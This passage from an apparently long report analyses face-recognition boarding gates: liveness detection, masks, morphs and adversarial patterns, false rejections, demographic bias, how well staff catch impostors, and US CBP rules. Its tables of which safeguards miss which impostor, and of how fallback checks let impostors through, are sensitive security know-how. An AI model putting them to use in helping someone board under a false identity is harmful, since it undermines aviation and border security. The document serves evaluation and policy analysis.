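Biometric Update's *DHS S&T announces new remote biometric identity validation rally* notes that the Maryland facility can be rearranged to imitate different places, and DHS has already used it for the airport checks described in the first section. Those tests measured how well the systems handled honest volunteers. Testers could add attackers to the queue to measure a boarding gate's IAPAR, the missing figure, with the real camera, a gallery of realistic size and people walking up at their own pace. They could also vary the light and repeat each attack enough times to get useful confidence limits. But actors playing gate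 staff know they are in a test, and may look at faces more carefully than staff boarding a late flight.

In a red-team trial, an authorised team attacks a gate in service without warning the staff. It's the only kind of test that would reveal that an operator had never switched on the liveness detector, or had loosened its threshold after complaints about queues. The weakness of such a trial is the small number of attempts. If 20 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be 14%, and the staff may be on their guard after the first few.

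Little of this testing is public. The Madrid pilot comes closest to an operational test with attackers, but it included only a few dozen attempts, and those were on border-control equipment. Kneron's demonstration at Schiphol was reported without the number of attempts. Agencies may well run red-team trials and keep the results secret, since publishing a weakness would help attackers until the operator fixed it. Passengers and outside researchers then have to rely on tests of other equipment.

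| Test | What it can show about a boarding gate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's stored pictures | Which detectors are better at which attacks | The gate's camera, extra sensors, matcher and staff |
| Laboratory certificate | A product withstood particular attacks | Miss rates below a few per cent, and other cameras or settings |
| DHS remote-identity trial | How independent results compare with vendors' claims, for attacks and for honest users | Gate cameras, distance and a moving queue |
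| Mock airport with attackers | How often an attack beats the whole system | How alert staff are on a working day |
| Red-team trial on a live gate | Whether this gate, as configured and staffed, can be beaten | Precise rates |

### Whether the tests cover adversarial patterns

The standard defines a presentation attack as presenting an object or a human characteristic to the camera "in a fashion intended to interfere with system policy". Patterned spectacles and computed face paint fit that definition, so a laboratory could test them. It is unclear whether any major test has done so. NIST's six unnamed attack types could include an adversarial pattern, since researchers had published several by 2023, but they could equally be make-up and various masks. The published descriptions of the DHS classes mention prints, screens and masks, and class C is broad enough to cover almost any attack.

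Adversarial patterns are harder to test fairly than silicone masks. A tester can present the same mask to every product, but an adversarial pattern is computed against a particular network and often works poorly against others. A failed attack might therefore show only that the tester computed the pattern against the wrong network. Testing with stored pictures makes this problem worse, because the tester cannot adapt the pattern after the camera has recorded it.

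A proper test would therefore need a new pattern made for each product, with the amount of computing and the level of access to the matcher both stated. It would also need to cover the whole system, because the attack detector may miss a pattern that fools the matcher, or may catch it at once. The nearest example is still Yang and colleagues' test of printed face pieces on complete phones and access-control systems. A certificate based on photographs and masks offers little assurance against that kind of attack, even if the detector caught every photograph and mask.

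## How attacks and defences cause false rejections

An attack is the least likely reason for a gate to reject a passenger who is entitled to board. In 2017, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) piloted face boarding at nine US airports. The DHS inspector general's audit, *Progress Made, but CBP Faces Challenges Implementing a Biometric Capability* (2018), puts the match rate at 98%, but CBP confirmed only 85% of all passengers by face. On a flight with 420 passengers, that would leave 63 unconfirmed. If the 98% covers only passengers whose picture reached the matcher, which seems the most likely reading, about seven of the 63 failed to match and the other 56 were never compared. The auditors blamed poor network connections, a lack of dedicated staff, and delays that left too little time for boarding. Missing or poor photographs also made some age groups and nationalities hard to match.

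Cameras and matchers have improved since 2017, but ordinary failures like these still occur. Attacks and the defences against them add several more ways for a gate to reject the right person.

| Cause | Whom the gate refuses | Does an attacker intend it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate evasion | The person wearing the disguise or pattern | Yes | Laboratory tests |
| Interference with the camera, light or network | Anyone in the queue | Yes, if it is sabotage | Field evidence of accidental faults and laboratory tests in dim light; deliberate interference is only plausible |
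| Damaged, replaced or poisoned reference | The person whose record it is | Sometimes | Field evidence for poor photographs, laboratory tests for morphs; deliberate replacement is only plausible |
| Another person has boarded under the passenger's identity | The rightful passenger | Usually not | Field evidence of accidental mismatches; a plausible mechanism for the refusal |
| Liveness false alarm | A genuine passenger | No | Laboratory tests |
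| Threshold raised after attacks | Passengers with poor pictures | Usually not | Simulation with real border photographs |

### Evasion and interference

In an evasion attack, the refused passenger is the attacker. Someone with a valid booking might paint their face to keep their departure out of the biometric record. Even random patterns made some matches fail in the *Adversarial Camouflage* tests, so a gate might also refuse a football supporter in face paint who isn't trying to hide.

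If somebody blocks the camera's view, changes the light or disrupts the network, the gate may fail to recognise the next passenger. Grother and colleagues describe similar failures that happen by accident. Sunglasses can stop the software from finding a face, a quality check inside the camera can reject the picture, and some faults disappear only after a restart. If the software can't make a template from the picture, the system may reject the passenger without any sign that it has done so.

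DHS's phone test suggests that liveness detectors flag more genuine users in dim light. Howard and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results of all nine detectors to separate the effect of light from differences between detectors and phones. They estimate that a typical detector that flags 1.4% of genuine users in office light would flag 5.4% in dim light. On a flight of 420, that would be about 23 people instead of six. The testers controlled the light inside an enclosure, so the test doesn't show whether an attacker could darken a staffed gate without anyone noticing.

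An attacker might also want the camera to fail for everyone, so as to avoid the face check. During the US pilot, airlines moved passengers to paper boarding when cameras or the network malfunctioned. Someone travelling on another person's passport may prefer to be checked by a hurried member of staff than by a face matcher. The tactic is plausible, but there is no well-known case of anyone using it at a boarding gate.

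### A bad reference photo

If someone replaced a traveller's only stored photograph with another face, the gate would refuse the traveller on every flight until an official corrected the record. Travellers with several photographs on file are much safer, because only one of them has to match. A US citizen with only a passport picture on file would not have this protection.

A morph replaces only part of the face, but it can still cause a gate to reject the person who applied for the passport. Apila's figures imply that, at a threshold of 0.640, a contributor matched the morph only 48.5% of the time on average, whereas the same threshold rejected hardly any genuine pairs of controlled portraits. The applicant in a morphing scheme is an accomplice who has accepted this risk. An innocent traveller whose photograph someone had replaced completely would be rejected far more often.

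"Poisoning" more often refers to training data than to stored photographs. Kilany and Mahfouz use it for attacks that insert false examples into the data a network learns from. In principle, an attacker could use this method to train a matcher to misrecognise a particular person, but would need to get the examples into the developer's training data.

Grother and colleagues warn that an undetected false match can also lead to wrong updates in the border agency's systems. If the agency later used the wrong person's photograph as a reference, that person would match more easily next time. The rightful traveller would still match their older photographs, so such errors threaten security more than the traveller's access. The traveller would lose access only if those photographs disappeared or the system stopped using them.

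### When another passenger has already used the identity

A false acceptance can cause a false rejection later in the same queue. Grother and colleagues describe how this can happen by accident between two passengers on one flight, here called A and B:

1. A looks into the camera. The picture is poor, and B's reference photo scores above the threshold and higher than A's own.
2. A's true identity drops from first place on the system's list of candidates, usually to second. Staff don't normally see this list, so nothing looks wrong.
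3. The gate opens for A and records that B has boarded.
4. B reaches the camera and matches B's own photograph correctly. If the system lets each identity board only once, it refuses B. Otherwise B boards too, and the log shows B boarding twice.

If B has already boarded when A is wrongly matched to B, a system that lets each passenger board only once refuses A instead of B.

The mismatches that the NIST author saw during the airport visits of June 2019 were accidents of this kind, not attacks. Grother and colleagues give no count and don't make clear whether any gate then refused the rightful passenger. They expect airline staff would usually sort out such a mix-up and might come to recognise the problem.

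During those visits, a camera also accidentally matched airline staff to passengers. If the system recorded such a match as a boarding, it could reject the real passenger as already boarded when they reached the front of the queue.

An impostor wearing a mask of B could cause B to be refused in the same way. The impostor would usually not want this, since B would protest and staff might start looking for the person who had boarded in B's name. Someone could also do this deliberately to keep B off the flight, but this attack remains hypothetical.

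The matcher's published miss rate already includes accidental mix-ups between booked passengers. Each mix-up leads to at most one refusal, normally of the passenger whom the system mistook someone else for. A refusal caused by an impostor from outside the gallery would be in addition to these.

Some people may be more likely than others to be impersonated this way. Biometrics researchers call someone a "lamb" if their stored photographs produce unusually many false matches. Grother and colleagues raise the possibility that having dozens of photographs on file makes a traveller a lamb, but their experiment wasn't designed to settle the question. If so, the extra photographs that help the system recognise frequent travellers would also make it easier for others to board as them.

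### Refusals on a flight of 420

The most accurate matcher in NIST's simulation, VisionLabs-10, missed 0.13% of passengers with one stored photograph each. On a full flight of 420, that comes to

$$420\times0.0013\approx0.5$$

or about one refusal every two flights. A liveness detector that flags 1% of genuine passengers adds

$$420\times0.01=4.2$$

so switching it on increases the number of refusals about ninefold. If the false alarms occurred independently, only about one flight in 70 would board without any.

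In Ngan and colleagues' test, the lowest false-alarm rate at which any single detector missed no more than 1% of Type 4 attacks, a type NIST hasn't named, was 20%. At that rate, the detector would stop 84 people. Adding the scores of four detectors reduced the rate to 15.9%, which would still stop 67 people.

| Source of refusals | Share of genuine passengers | People on a flight of 420 |
|---|---|---|
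| Best matcher in NIST's simulation | 0.13% | 0.5 |
| The same matcher, with single comparisons about 100 times stricter | 0.61% | 2.6 |
| Liveness detector set to 1% false alarms | 1% | 4 |
| Typical liveness detector in dim light, as Howard and colleagues estimate | 5.4% | 23 |
| Four detectors combined, missing 1% of Type 4 attacks | 15.9% | 67 |
| Best single detector, missing 1% of Type 4 attacks | 20% | 84 |

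A detector's error rate in use may differ greatly from its nominal setting. In the DHS phone test, one detector with a 1% target flagged between 25% and 44% of genuine users in good office light, depending on the phone. An operator would notice such a failure on the first flight. A rise from 1% to 3% would be easier to miss, although it would send another eight people to the staff.

Letting flagged passengers try again reduces refusals. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of passengers, or four people, and half of them get through on a second attempt, only two need help. But the gate can't offer a second attempt only to honest people, so attackers benefit too.

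The second row of the table shows roughly what happens if an operator responds to impersonation by raising the match threshold. It comes from NIST's simulation with 42,000 people in the gallery, where each comparison has to be about 100 times stricter than with 420. VisionLabs-10 missed nearly five times as many passengers with the larger gallery. The share missed by an algorithm from the American company Rank One rose from 1.06% to 5.71%, or from about four people per flight to 24. These figures slightly exaggerate the effect of the threshold, since a larger gallery also contains more lookalikes.

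A stricter threshold causes few extra false rejections with some matchers and many with others. It mainly affects passengers with old reference photos or poor live pictures, and it continues to affect them even if attackers no longer use the attack it was meant to stop.

### One attacker in a million

Nobody knows how many passengers attack boarding gates. Suppose it is one in a million, and call this share $\pi$. The chance that a liveness alarm is a real attack is then

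$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi(1-\text{APCER})}{\pi(1-\text{APCER})+(1-\pi)\,\text{BPCER}}$$

If one passenger in a million is an attacker, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag about 10,000 genuine travellers for every attacker it caught, even if it never missed an attack. A flagged passenger would therefore have only about a one in 10,000 chance of being an attacker. A million passengers would fill roughly 2,400 flights of 420 people. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, the detector would flag about 200,000 genuine travellers across those flights.

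Catching attacks more reliably can't improve these odds, because the calculation already assumes that the detector catches the only attacker. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in a million before half the alarms were real. A laboratory would need about three million genuine presentations without an alarm to demonstrate that rate at the usual 95% confidence level.

The conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumed number of attackers. If one passenger in 10,000 were an attacker, or one on every 24th flight, genuine travellers would still set off 99% of the alarms. An alarm at the gate is therefore a reason to check someone's papers but very weak evidence of wrongdoing.

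### Which error to limit first

NIST's test had two settings, one that limits false alarms and one that limits missed attacks. Ngan and colleagues recommend the first for uses such as e-gates, where the operator can't tolerate many refusals and undetected fraud is either rare or not too costly. They suggest the second for access to a bank account, where fraud is expensive and a customer can put up with another check. DHS put convenience first in its 2024 phone trial, for which Biometric Update reports a target of 1% false alarms.

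A rough calculation supports this choice for boarding. Suppose the one attacker in a million uses a Type 4 attack. The detector that performs best at a 1% false alarm rate misses 13% of these attacks, while the one that performs best at a 1% missed attack rate raises false alarms for 20% of genuine passengers. Per million passengers, switching from the first to the second would prevent 0.12 successful attacks on average and cause 190,000 more false alarms, or about 1.6 million for each attack prevented. If each false alarm takes one staff member a minute to resolve, preventing one attack would take around 26,000 hours of staff time.

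The security argument against NIST's choice is first that the assumed number of attackers may be too low. Operators can count only the attacks they notice, so a detector that misses most masks will make masks look rare. Attackers can also choose which gate to try. If a gate became known as an easy target and attracted 100 attackers per million passengers instead of one, the number of false alarms per attack prevented would fall to about 16,000. Preventing an attack might also be worth that many false alarms, particularly if the attack would have put someone on an aircraft whom the authorities were trying to keep off.

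Fixing the false-alarm rate also does not limit the share of attacks that succeed. At 1% false alarms, the median detector in NIST's test missed 82% of silicone masks. Researchers who put security first therefore fix the share of missed attacks and then measure false alarms. *FD-MAD* (2026), a paper on morph detection, reports the share of genuine photographs flagged when the detector misses 1% or 20% of morphs, and treats those false alarms as the drawback of that level of security.

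For silicone masks, the best detector in NIST's test kept both false alarms and missed attacks very low, so the operator hardly has to trade one for the other. For a boarding gate, it seems sensible to limit false alarms first, but to reject any detector that misses a large share of plausible attacks at that setting. A better detector can reduce both errors, while making a poor one stricter mostly means rejecting more honest passengers.

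### Whether false alarms fall evenly

To compare liveness false alarms by race and sex for NIST, Ngan and colleagues set each detector to flag about 3% of white men and then measured how often it flagged other groups. Some detectors flagged no more than about 4% of any group, but at least one flagged more than 10% of some group. No group did consistently worse across detectors, but a gate may run only one detector, and it could be one that flags the passenger's group unusually often. The groups differed in size, with 9,265 pictures of white women but only 665 of Asian men.

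In *Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection*, Ntung, Tuyisenge and Ndibwile (2026) compared detectors on pictures of African, East Asian and Central Asian people. Their most accurate network flagged 0.73% of genuine African faces and 0.47% of genuine East Asian faces as fake, a difference of about one person on a flight of 420. It flagged 2.89% of genuine Central Asian faces, and an older type of network flagged 10.44%, or about 44 people if all 420 passengers were Central Asian.

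The researchers had left Central Asian faces out of the training data, so these higher rates show what can happen to a group that a detector has never seen, not that Central Asian faces are harder to judge. The small gap between African and East Asian faces may be larger at a real gate, because the researchers brightened the pictures and increased their contrast by different amounts for different ethnic groups. A gate could do this only by first guessing each passenger's ethnicity.

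The face matcher's false matches differ more consistently between groups, and they affect which passengers are likely to find that someone else has already boarded under their identity. In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026), one matcher's false-match rate was 2.5 times the median of all groups for Indian faces and 0.3 times the median for white faces. The rate for women was 2.5 times the rate for men, and the rate for people aged 50 and over was 2.6 times the average. Seven openly available matchers had smaller gaps, with the highest group's rate about three times the lowest on ordinary photographs. The study is about forensic comparisons, but NIST's simulation of boarding also found higher rates for women.

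Grother and colleagues infer one or two mismatches per flight from the highest false-positive rate they found among Asian women, about one in 333. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that every passenger is an Asian woman and ignores that a passenger's own photograph normally scores higher than anyone else's. Grother and colleagues found much smaller differences in how often matchers missed genuine passengers. Many algorithms missed women slightly more often than men, but the gap was small or absent among the most accurate ones.

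Less is known about how age affects liveness alarms. The 2017 pilot had trouble matching some age groups, but the auditors attributed this to missing or poor photographs. Children and very short adults may also fail before matching or liveness detection, because the camera is too high to get a usable picture of them.

The evidence on head coverings and disability consists mostly of plausible mechanisms. A scarf or hat can hide or shade parts of the face that a detector uses. A wheelchair user may sit below the camera's view, and someone who can't turn their head or follow a moving point may fail an active liveness check. NIST's analysis of false alarms didn't cover any of these groups.

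Medical masks are a clearer case, because the best evasion detectors in NIST's test caught every protective face mask. A detector that catches masks worn for evasion will presumably also flag a passenger who wears one to avoid infection, because it can't detect the reason for wearing it. This is easily solved if the passenger can safely take the mask off for a moment. If not, the passenger is more likely to be refused as the detector gets better at spotting masks.

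## What a wrong decision leads to at the gate

A wrong decision at the gate may be discovered within seconds, after the aircraft lands, or never. The timing depends largely on what the person at the camera wanted, because each remaining safeguard catches only some kinds of impostor.

### Who might attack a boarding gate

A stowaway tries to board a flight without a booking on it. Anyone who reaches the gate has normally passed the airport's security checkpoint, so the most likely stowaway is a passenger with a ticket to somewhere else. Two passengers might also swap flights after security so that one can reach a country whose visa rules would have stopped that passenger at check-in. Other impostors use someone else's name for the whole journey, perhaps to avoid a watchlist or, like the buyers of the morphed Slovenian passports, to reach a country where they can ask for asylum.

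Overstaying in the United States can bar a foreign visitor from returning for years, as DHS explains in the exit rule it published in the Federal Register (2025), so a visitor may want a false record of departure. One who stays but sends an accomplice to board in their name appears to have left on time. DHS estimates that 853,955 people who had arrived by air or sea overstayed in the 2022 fiscal year. Many people have the motive, then, but nobody knows how many have tried this. Grother and colleagues point out that the accomplice must either not want to return to the United States or have other documents for doing so.

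Someone who wants to cause disruption doesn't need to board. Disabling the cameras means staff have to go back to checking paper documents for the whole flight, which causes delay and perhaps publicity.

Grother and colleagues distinguish casual attacks from active ones. A casual attacker makes little effort and hopes to match somebody by luck without the staff noticing. An active attacker deliberately imitates a person, for instance with a mask. A casual attack can work for a stowaway, who doesn't mind whose name the gate records. The confederate, the swapped passengers and the user of a borrowed name must each match a particular identity, so they need an active attack, a doctored reference photo, or a member of staff who lets them through.

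Some people who look like casual attackers have just gone to the wrong gate. One NIST author admits to accidentally trying to board at the gate next door several times, using a paper pass.

### Which safeguards catch which impostor

Security screening limits what an impostor can carry on board, whatever name they use. It can't catch a swap that takes place afterwards.

If the system matches a stowaway to a passenger who also turns up, two people try to board under one name. The system may raise an alert, or the two may meet at the same seat, though on a half-empty flight the stowaway can sit elsewhere. Airlines also usually count the people on board, and Grother and colleagues expect that the count may expose a stowaway.

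A headcount can reveal an extra passenger but not a substitution. Suppose 420 people have booked and 410 turn up. If a stowaway matches one of the 410, there are 411 people on board but only 410 names in the log. If the stowaway matches one of the ten absentees, both numbers are 411 and the headcount reveals no discrepancy. About one chance match in 42 would be with an absentee. At NIST's threshold, where one stranger in 3,333 matches a booked passenger, a casual stowaway would get past both the matcher and the headcount in about one attempt in 140,000.

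When someone deliberately impersonates a passenger, a duplicate ticket or seat usually won't expose them, because the real passenger has agreed to stay away.

Border officials at the destination may compare the traveller with a passport again. They can often catch passengers who have swapped flights, because each one's passport doesn't match anybody on that flight's manifest. They are less likely to catch a morphed passport photo, since it can fool an arrival gate too. Domestic flights have no border check on arrival, and on international flights the check comes too late to keep anyone off the aircraft.

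| Attack | Duplicate alert or seat conflict | Passenger count | Staff comparing face and passport | Check on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stowaway matched to a passenger who also boards | Likely to catch it | Should catch it | May catch it | May catch it |
| Stowaway matched to an absent passenger | No | No | May catch it | May catch it |
| Two travellers swapping flights | No | No | May catch it | Likely to catch it on an international flight |
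| Person using another's name and passport | No | No | May catch it, less often with a morph | May catch it, less often with a morph |
| Confederate standing in for a visa-holder | No | No | May catch it | Only in the destination country, which may not tell the United States |
| Disruption of the cameras | No | No | Likely to notice | No |

Apart from the arrival check, only staff who compare the passenger's face with a document have a chance of catching any of the substitutions.

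### The false departure record

If the confederate gets through, CBP records the visa-holder's departure as confirmed by a face match. Officials then have less reason to look for that person than if the record were based only on the airline's manifest. Grother and colleagues expect that the government would miss the overstay and the airline would face no consequences. The airline, which often owns the camera, therefore has little commercial reason to pay for protection against this attack.

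Officials could still discover the deception later if they had a reason to check. DHS can keep records of foreign visitors, including their photographs, for up to 75 years, according to Biometric Update's *DHS expands biometric entry-exit, CBP to photograph all noncitizens at US borders*, so an investigator could re-examine the photograph of the person who boarded. The visa-holder might also come to official attention inside the country after supposedly leaving it.

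An accident can produce a false record too. If the gate matches a passer-by to a passenger who then misses the flight, the log may show that the passenger left. CBP's *Facial Comparison for APIS Compliance Test* (2025), a notice to airlines, calls such a record unlikely and refers affected travellers to a DHS redress programme. Travellers must know about the mistake to ask for a correction, and they might not find out until their next visa application or border crossing.

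### When the gate refuses the right person

A refused passenger may get a second try at the camera, though in June 2019 the NIST author saw staff send passengers to the manual document check. The passenger then usually boards a little late. CBP's 2025 notice names NEC-3 as its algorithm, although parts of the notice date from 2023. In NIST's simulation, NEC-3 failed to recognize about 1% of passengers, so staff on most large flights would have at least one passenger to check by hand.

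The government's record of such a departure contains a name but no matching face. Grother and colleagues say this may lead the border agency to make overstay inquiries about a person who has left. The agency also holds a boarding photograph that it can't connect with anyone. DHS says it won't treat a missing match as a breach of the traveller's obligations if the technology failed.

Foreign passengers can fare worse than citizens. CBP's *Biometric Air Exit Business Requirements* (2018), which airlines had to sign before using the matching service, required staff to check the passport themselves if a US citizen failed to match, but to call CBP if a non-citizen did. If no officer resolved the case in time, the airline could leave the passenger behind. Under the 2025 rule, staff check the documents and can choose whether to call CBP for further inspection, though CBP officers can also decide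 to come themselves.

If an officer comes, they can interview the traveller and use a mobile biometric device. If the inspection finds nothing against the traveller, they can board. In the Federal Register, DHS acknowledges that mismatches have improperly delayed some travellers or caused them other harm, but gives no numbers.

### The fallback as a second way in

*Solving the Border Control Problem*, a study of people with exceptional face recognition skills, points out that when an automatic passport gate fails, a person has to compare the traveller's face with a document. The same is true at boarding. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) measured how accurately trained people make this comparison. Thirty officers at the Sydney passport office had ten seconds to compare each person in front of them with a photograph. They rejected 6% of genuine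 photographs and accepted 14% of photographs that showed somebody else.

At error rates like these, few honest passengers fail both checks. If the gate refuses 1% of honest passengers and staff then turn away 6% of those, the share is 0.06%, or about one person in every four flights with 420 passengers each.

An impostor, however, needs to pass only one of the two checks. If the gate accepts the impostor with probability $a$, and staff accept someone the gate has refused with probability $h$, then

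$$P(\text{boards})=a+(1-a)\,h$$

An undisguised confederate almost never matches the visa-holder, so $a$ is close to zero and the impostor's chance of getting through is about $h$. At the Sydney officers' error rate, that would be 14%, however good the matcher. For a mask, suppose that the gate accepts 3% of attempts and staff accept 10% of the rest. The impostor's chance is then 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.10, or 12.7%. Tightening the gate until it accepted no masks would reduce this only to 10%.

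Because of this weakness, Grother and colleagues predict that a refused confederate could appeal to the airline's staff and probably board. An impostor posing as a US citizen could skip the face match altogether, because citizens can decline the photograph and show a passport. Biometric Update reports that, by CBP's figures, only 0.28% of departing air travellers opt out. With about one such passenger on a flight of 420, staff have time to examine each of them properly.

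The Sydney result may not carry over to boarding gates. The officers knew they were taking a test, and comparing faces was part of their job. Airline staff have less practice and are trying to get a flight out on time. But when the gate rejects a passenger, staff have a reason to look more closely, which the Sydney officers didn't have.

### How well people spot a wrong face

Real impostors could well succeed more than 14% of the time. White and colleagues used photographs only a few days old and picked each stand-in from 17 students of the same sex, whereas an impostor can look for a passport whose owner resembles them. Officers with long service did no better than recent recruits.

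Older photographs were harder to match. In a second test, most pairs consisted of pictures taken at least two years apart. Overall, officers and students judged 29% of genuine pairs to be different people and accepted about 11% of false pairs. An airline could not turn away 29% of the passengers it checks by hand, so gate staff presumably give most people the benefit of the doubt, which also helps impostors.

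Other experiments also show that the task is hard. Average accuracy in laboratory tests often lies between 60% and 90%, according to *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad*, and training courses improve it by about 6% or not at all. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* reports that people get worse under time pressure and miss more impostors as a session goes on. Impostors are also rare at real checks, while in most experiments half the pairs show different people. It isn't clear how much this matters, since *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites two studies in which rarity made no significant difference and one in which it led people to miss significantly more impostors.

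People are poor at noticing good masks too. Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (2020), in *Hyper-realistic Face Masks in a Live Passport-Checking Task*, set up a mock passport desk at the London Science Museum. Fifty-four visitors checked, with no time limit, a traveller who sat two metres away in a realistic silicone mask. The researchers asked them whether there was any reason, apart from the photograph, to refuse him entry. Only seven (13%) mentioned a mask.

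About half the visitors had a passport with the photograph of a different, real man who resembled the mask. Of these visitors, 8% accepted the mask wearer as the man in the photograph. That is only about two people, so the true rate could be several times higher or lower. The mask was an off-the-shelf model, not a copy of the man in the passport, and a custom mask would probably have fooled more visitors.

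When the researchers explained mask fraud and asked visitors directly whether the man was wearing a mask, 90% said yes. Every visitor saw him in the mask, so the experiment can't show how many would have said the same about a bare face. Visitors also knew from the question what to look for. Gate staff would get a similar hint only if a liveness detector raised an alarm and the screen displayed the reason.

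Sanders, Ueda and colleagues (2019), in *More human than human*, asked people to tell photographs of masks from photographs of real faces. Their error rate was 20% with unlimited time and 33% with half a second, compared with 50% for guessing. They also did worse with faces of a different race from their own.

The masked passenger on the 2010 Air Canada flight got past everyone who checked him in Hong Kong. According to Robertson and colleagues, he was discovered only when he took the mask off during the flight and a fellow traveller told the crew.

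### What staff do with the machine's answer

A green light may also make staff less likely to question a face. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants said whether the faces matched, saw the verdict of a simulated matcher that was right 92.3% of the time, and then answered again.

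Seeing the matcher's answer made people more accurate at every speed, with the largest gain at two seconds. Even so, they were less accurate on average than the matcher would have been alone, so they must have overruled some of its correct answers. When the matcher was wrong, seeing its answer made people less accurate.

The evidence about wrong answers comes from only six pairs of faces, two at each speed. An earlier version of the experiment, which used a different test, found the same pattern, but the effects weren't statistically significant. Participants also gave their own answer before seeing the matcher's. Gate staff usually see the light before they study the face, so they may rely on it more than the participants did.

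### Face boarding compared with paper

A paper boarding pass admits whoever holds it, unless staff compare the holder with a passport. Two friends can swap passes in seconds, but at a face recognition gate each would have to look like the other. Grother and colleagues conclude that a biometric system protects against stowaways and confederates better than the paper process does, if people use it and don't bypass it.

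Identity Week's *CBP doubles down on seamless Global Entry* reports that CBP's face comparisons have caught 22,000 people trying to travel under false identities, among more than 803 million travellers. That is about one in 36,500. The total isn't specific to boarding gates, and it doesn't show how many of these people an officer would have caught anyway, or how many others got through.

A face gate can remove the one check that might catch a substitution. Under the paper process, staff should look at both the passport and the passenger. Where face recognition has replaced the passport and boarding pass, staff may not look closely at the passport or the passenger. Speed adds to the problem. CBP's notice cites one airline that boarded 350people in 20 minutes, compared with a normal 45 minutes for another airline's aircraft of the same type. At one passenger every 3.4 seconds, staff have little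 time to study faces.

With paper, an impostor's chance of boarding is the share of impostors that a hurried glance lets through. With a face gate, staff examine only the few people it refuses, so they can check each one more carefully. Suppose the glance passes half of all impostors and the careful check passes 14%. An undisguised impostor then has a 14% chance at the face gate instead of 50%. But if the impostor has a likeness that the gate accepts 80% of the time, the chance is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.14, or about 83%. With these numbers, face boarding is more secure as long as the gate accepts fewer than about 42% of impostors' attempts.

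Face matchers accept most good photographs and rigid masks, so a gate without liveness detection could be fooled by one. Staff might still notice a passenger holding up a phone or wearing a rigid mask, but they are much less likely to notice a soft mask.

Face boarding therefore has its clearest advantage over paper against people who don't try to disguise themselves. That advantage largely disappears if staff give refused passengers the same quick glance as before and let them board.

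### When a match replaces the airline's identity check

Airlines flying to or from the United States must send CBP a manifest through its Advance Passenger Information System (APIS). They must also compare each travel document with the manifest and check that the document belongs to the traveller. Since 16 February 2023, CBP has run a test in which a face match can replace both checks. If the matching service finds the traveller in the gallery and the manifest is correct, the airline has met its obligation.

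CBP renewed the test in 2025 because funding problems and the aftermath of the pandemic had kept some airlines from joining. It runs until 16 February 2027, though CBP can extend it again or end it at any time. Airlines join voluntarily and buy their own cameras, which CBP expects to cost $5,000 to $20,000 per gate. Biometric Update's *New CBP rule paves the way for nationwide biometric exit system* describes the test as an "on-ramp" for airlines ahead of the binding exit rule. The notice lets any traveller opt out, but it predates the exit rule, which lets CBP require foreigners to be photographed.

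Staff must still check that every traveller has a valid passport or other travel document, but they needn't compare the passport with the traveller's face. The check catches someone with no papers, but an accomplice carrying the visa-holder's real passport would pass.

If the airline discovers that the service has matched a traveller to the wrong passenger, it must go back to checking documents by hand. But the test removes the comparison that would most easily reveal such a mistake, so staff would have to notice it some other way, for instance when the screen shows an elderly man's name but a young woman is at the gate.

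CBP lists two measures for evaluating the test: the share of travellers for whom it had a photograph, and how well the technology matched people to the right photograph, including any differences between demographic groups. The list may not be complete, but neither measure would show how often a mask succeeded, because an accepted impostor would be recorded as a correct match.

### What the rules require on liveness detection

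CBP's 2018 requirements for airlines and airports contain 20 conditions, which cover network security, signs for passengers, the deletion of photographs and a ban on equipment from certain Chinese manufacturers. None requires liveness detection, although the separate technical guide with detailed camera specifications could. The 2018 document also requires airlines to immediately report to CBP any attempt to deceive the system, including spoofing and intentional failure. Without liveness detection, airlines can report only the attempts that staff notice.

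The exit rule requires cameras to meet CBP's technical specifications but doesn't state what liveness detection, if any, those specifications require. An airline could comply with everything in these public documents whether it had good protection or none.

The Dutch government says its border gates check for a living person, as noted earlier, which shows that a state can build this check into its own equipment. But those are passport gates under a border authority, and an airline's boarding gate may come under different rules.

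The industry's main testing standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, has no pass mark. A law or purchasing contract would therefore have to set a limit on missed attacks for each type of attack and a limit on false alarms, and name the camera and threshold both limits apply to.

### Gates without stopping, or without staff

Border agencies are now trying to identify travellers without making them stop. The current US trials cover arrivals, mostly members of Global Entry, a programme for travellers CBP has vetted in advance. Biometric Update's *CBP biometric expansion at US borders moves ahead* describes one version in which a hidden camera photographs the traveller "mid-stride" in a corridor. CBP told The Points Guy that travellers in its trials walk through a capture zone and then speak briefly with an officer (*Global Entry camera capture technology trials*). CBP now wants walk-through cameras at 38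 airport terminals, Kimery (2026) reports in *CBP seeks walk-through biometric facial comparison at 38 airport terminals*.

Boarding could go the same way, with mixed effects on spoofing. At a normal walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, a passenger crosses a three-metre zone in about two seconds. That is too short for prompts or a reliable pulse reading, and depth is harder to measure while the face is further away. But a camera that takes 30 pictures a second would record about 60 of them from changing angles, which should make a flat photograph easier to expose. A well-made mask would still look right from most angles. The extra pictures help an impostor if the system accepts the best match among them, but they make spoofing harder if the whole sequence has to agree.

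The system also has to link each match to the right person. In a corridor with several people walking close together, an unmatched person could follow a matched one through. A barrier that admits one person at a time prevents this but makes people stop.

Removing staff from the gate takes away more protection than letting travellers walk through without stopping. *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* notes that automated systems at borders work under human operators who can overrule them. Travellers in the US walk-through trials still meet an officer. At an unattended boarding gate, nobody would see a printed face on a T-shirt, a phone held up to the lens or the edge of a mask at the neck. An alert guard caught one of the travellers whose morphed passports had already fooled automatic gates in Europe, a chance that would also be lost at an unattended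 gate.

An unattended gate would still refuse some honest passengers, so it would need a way to help them. If an operator helped over a video link, they would have to judge a face on a screen, probably while passengers waited at several other gates. The operator would also be relying on the same kind of picture that had just proved inadequate for the software.
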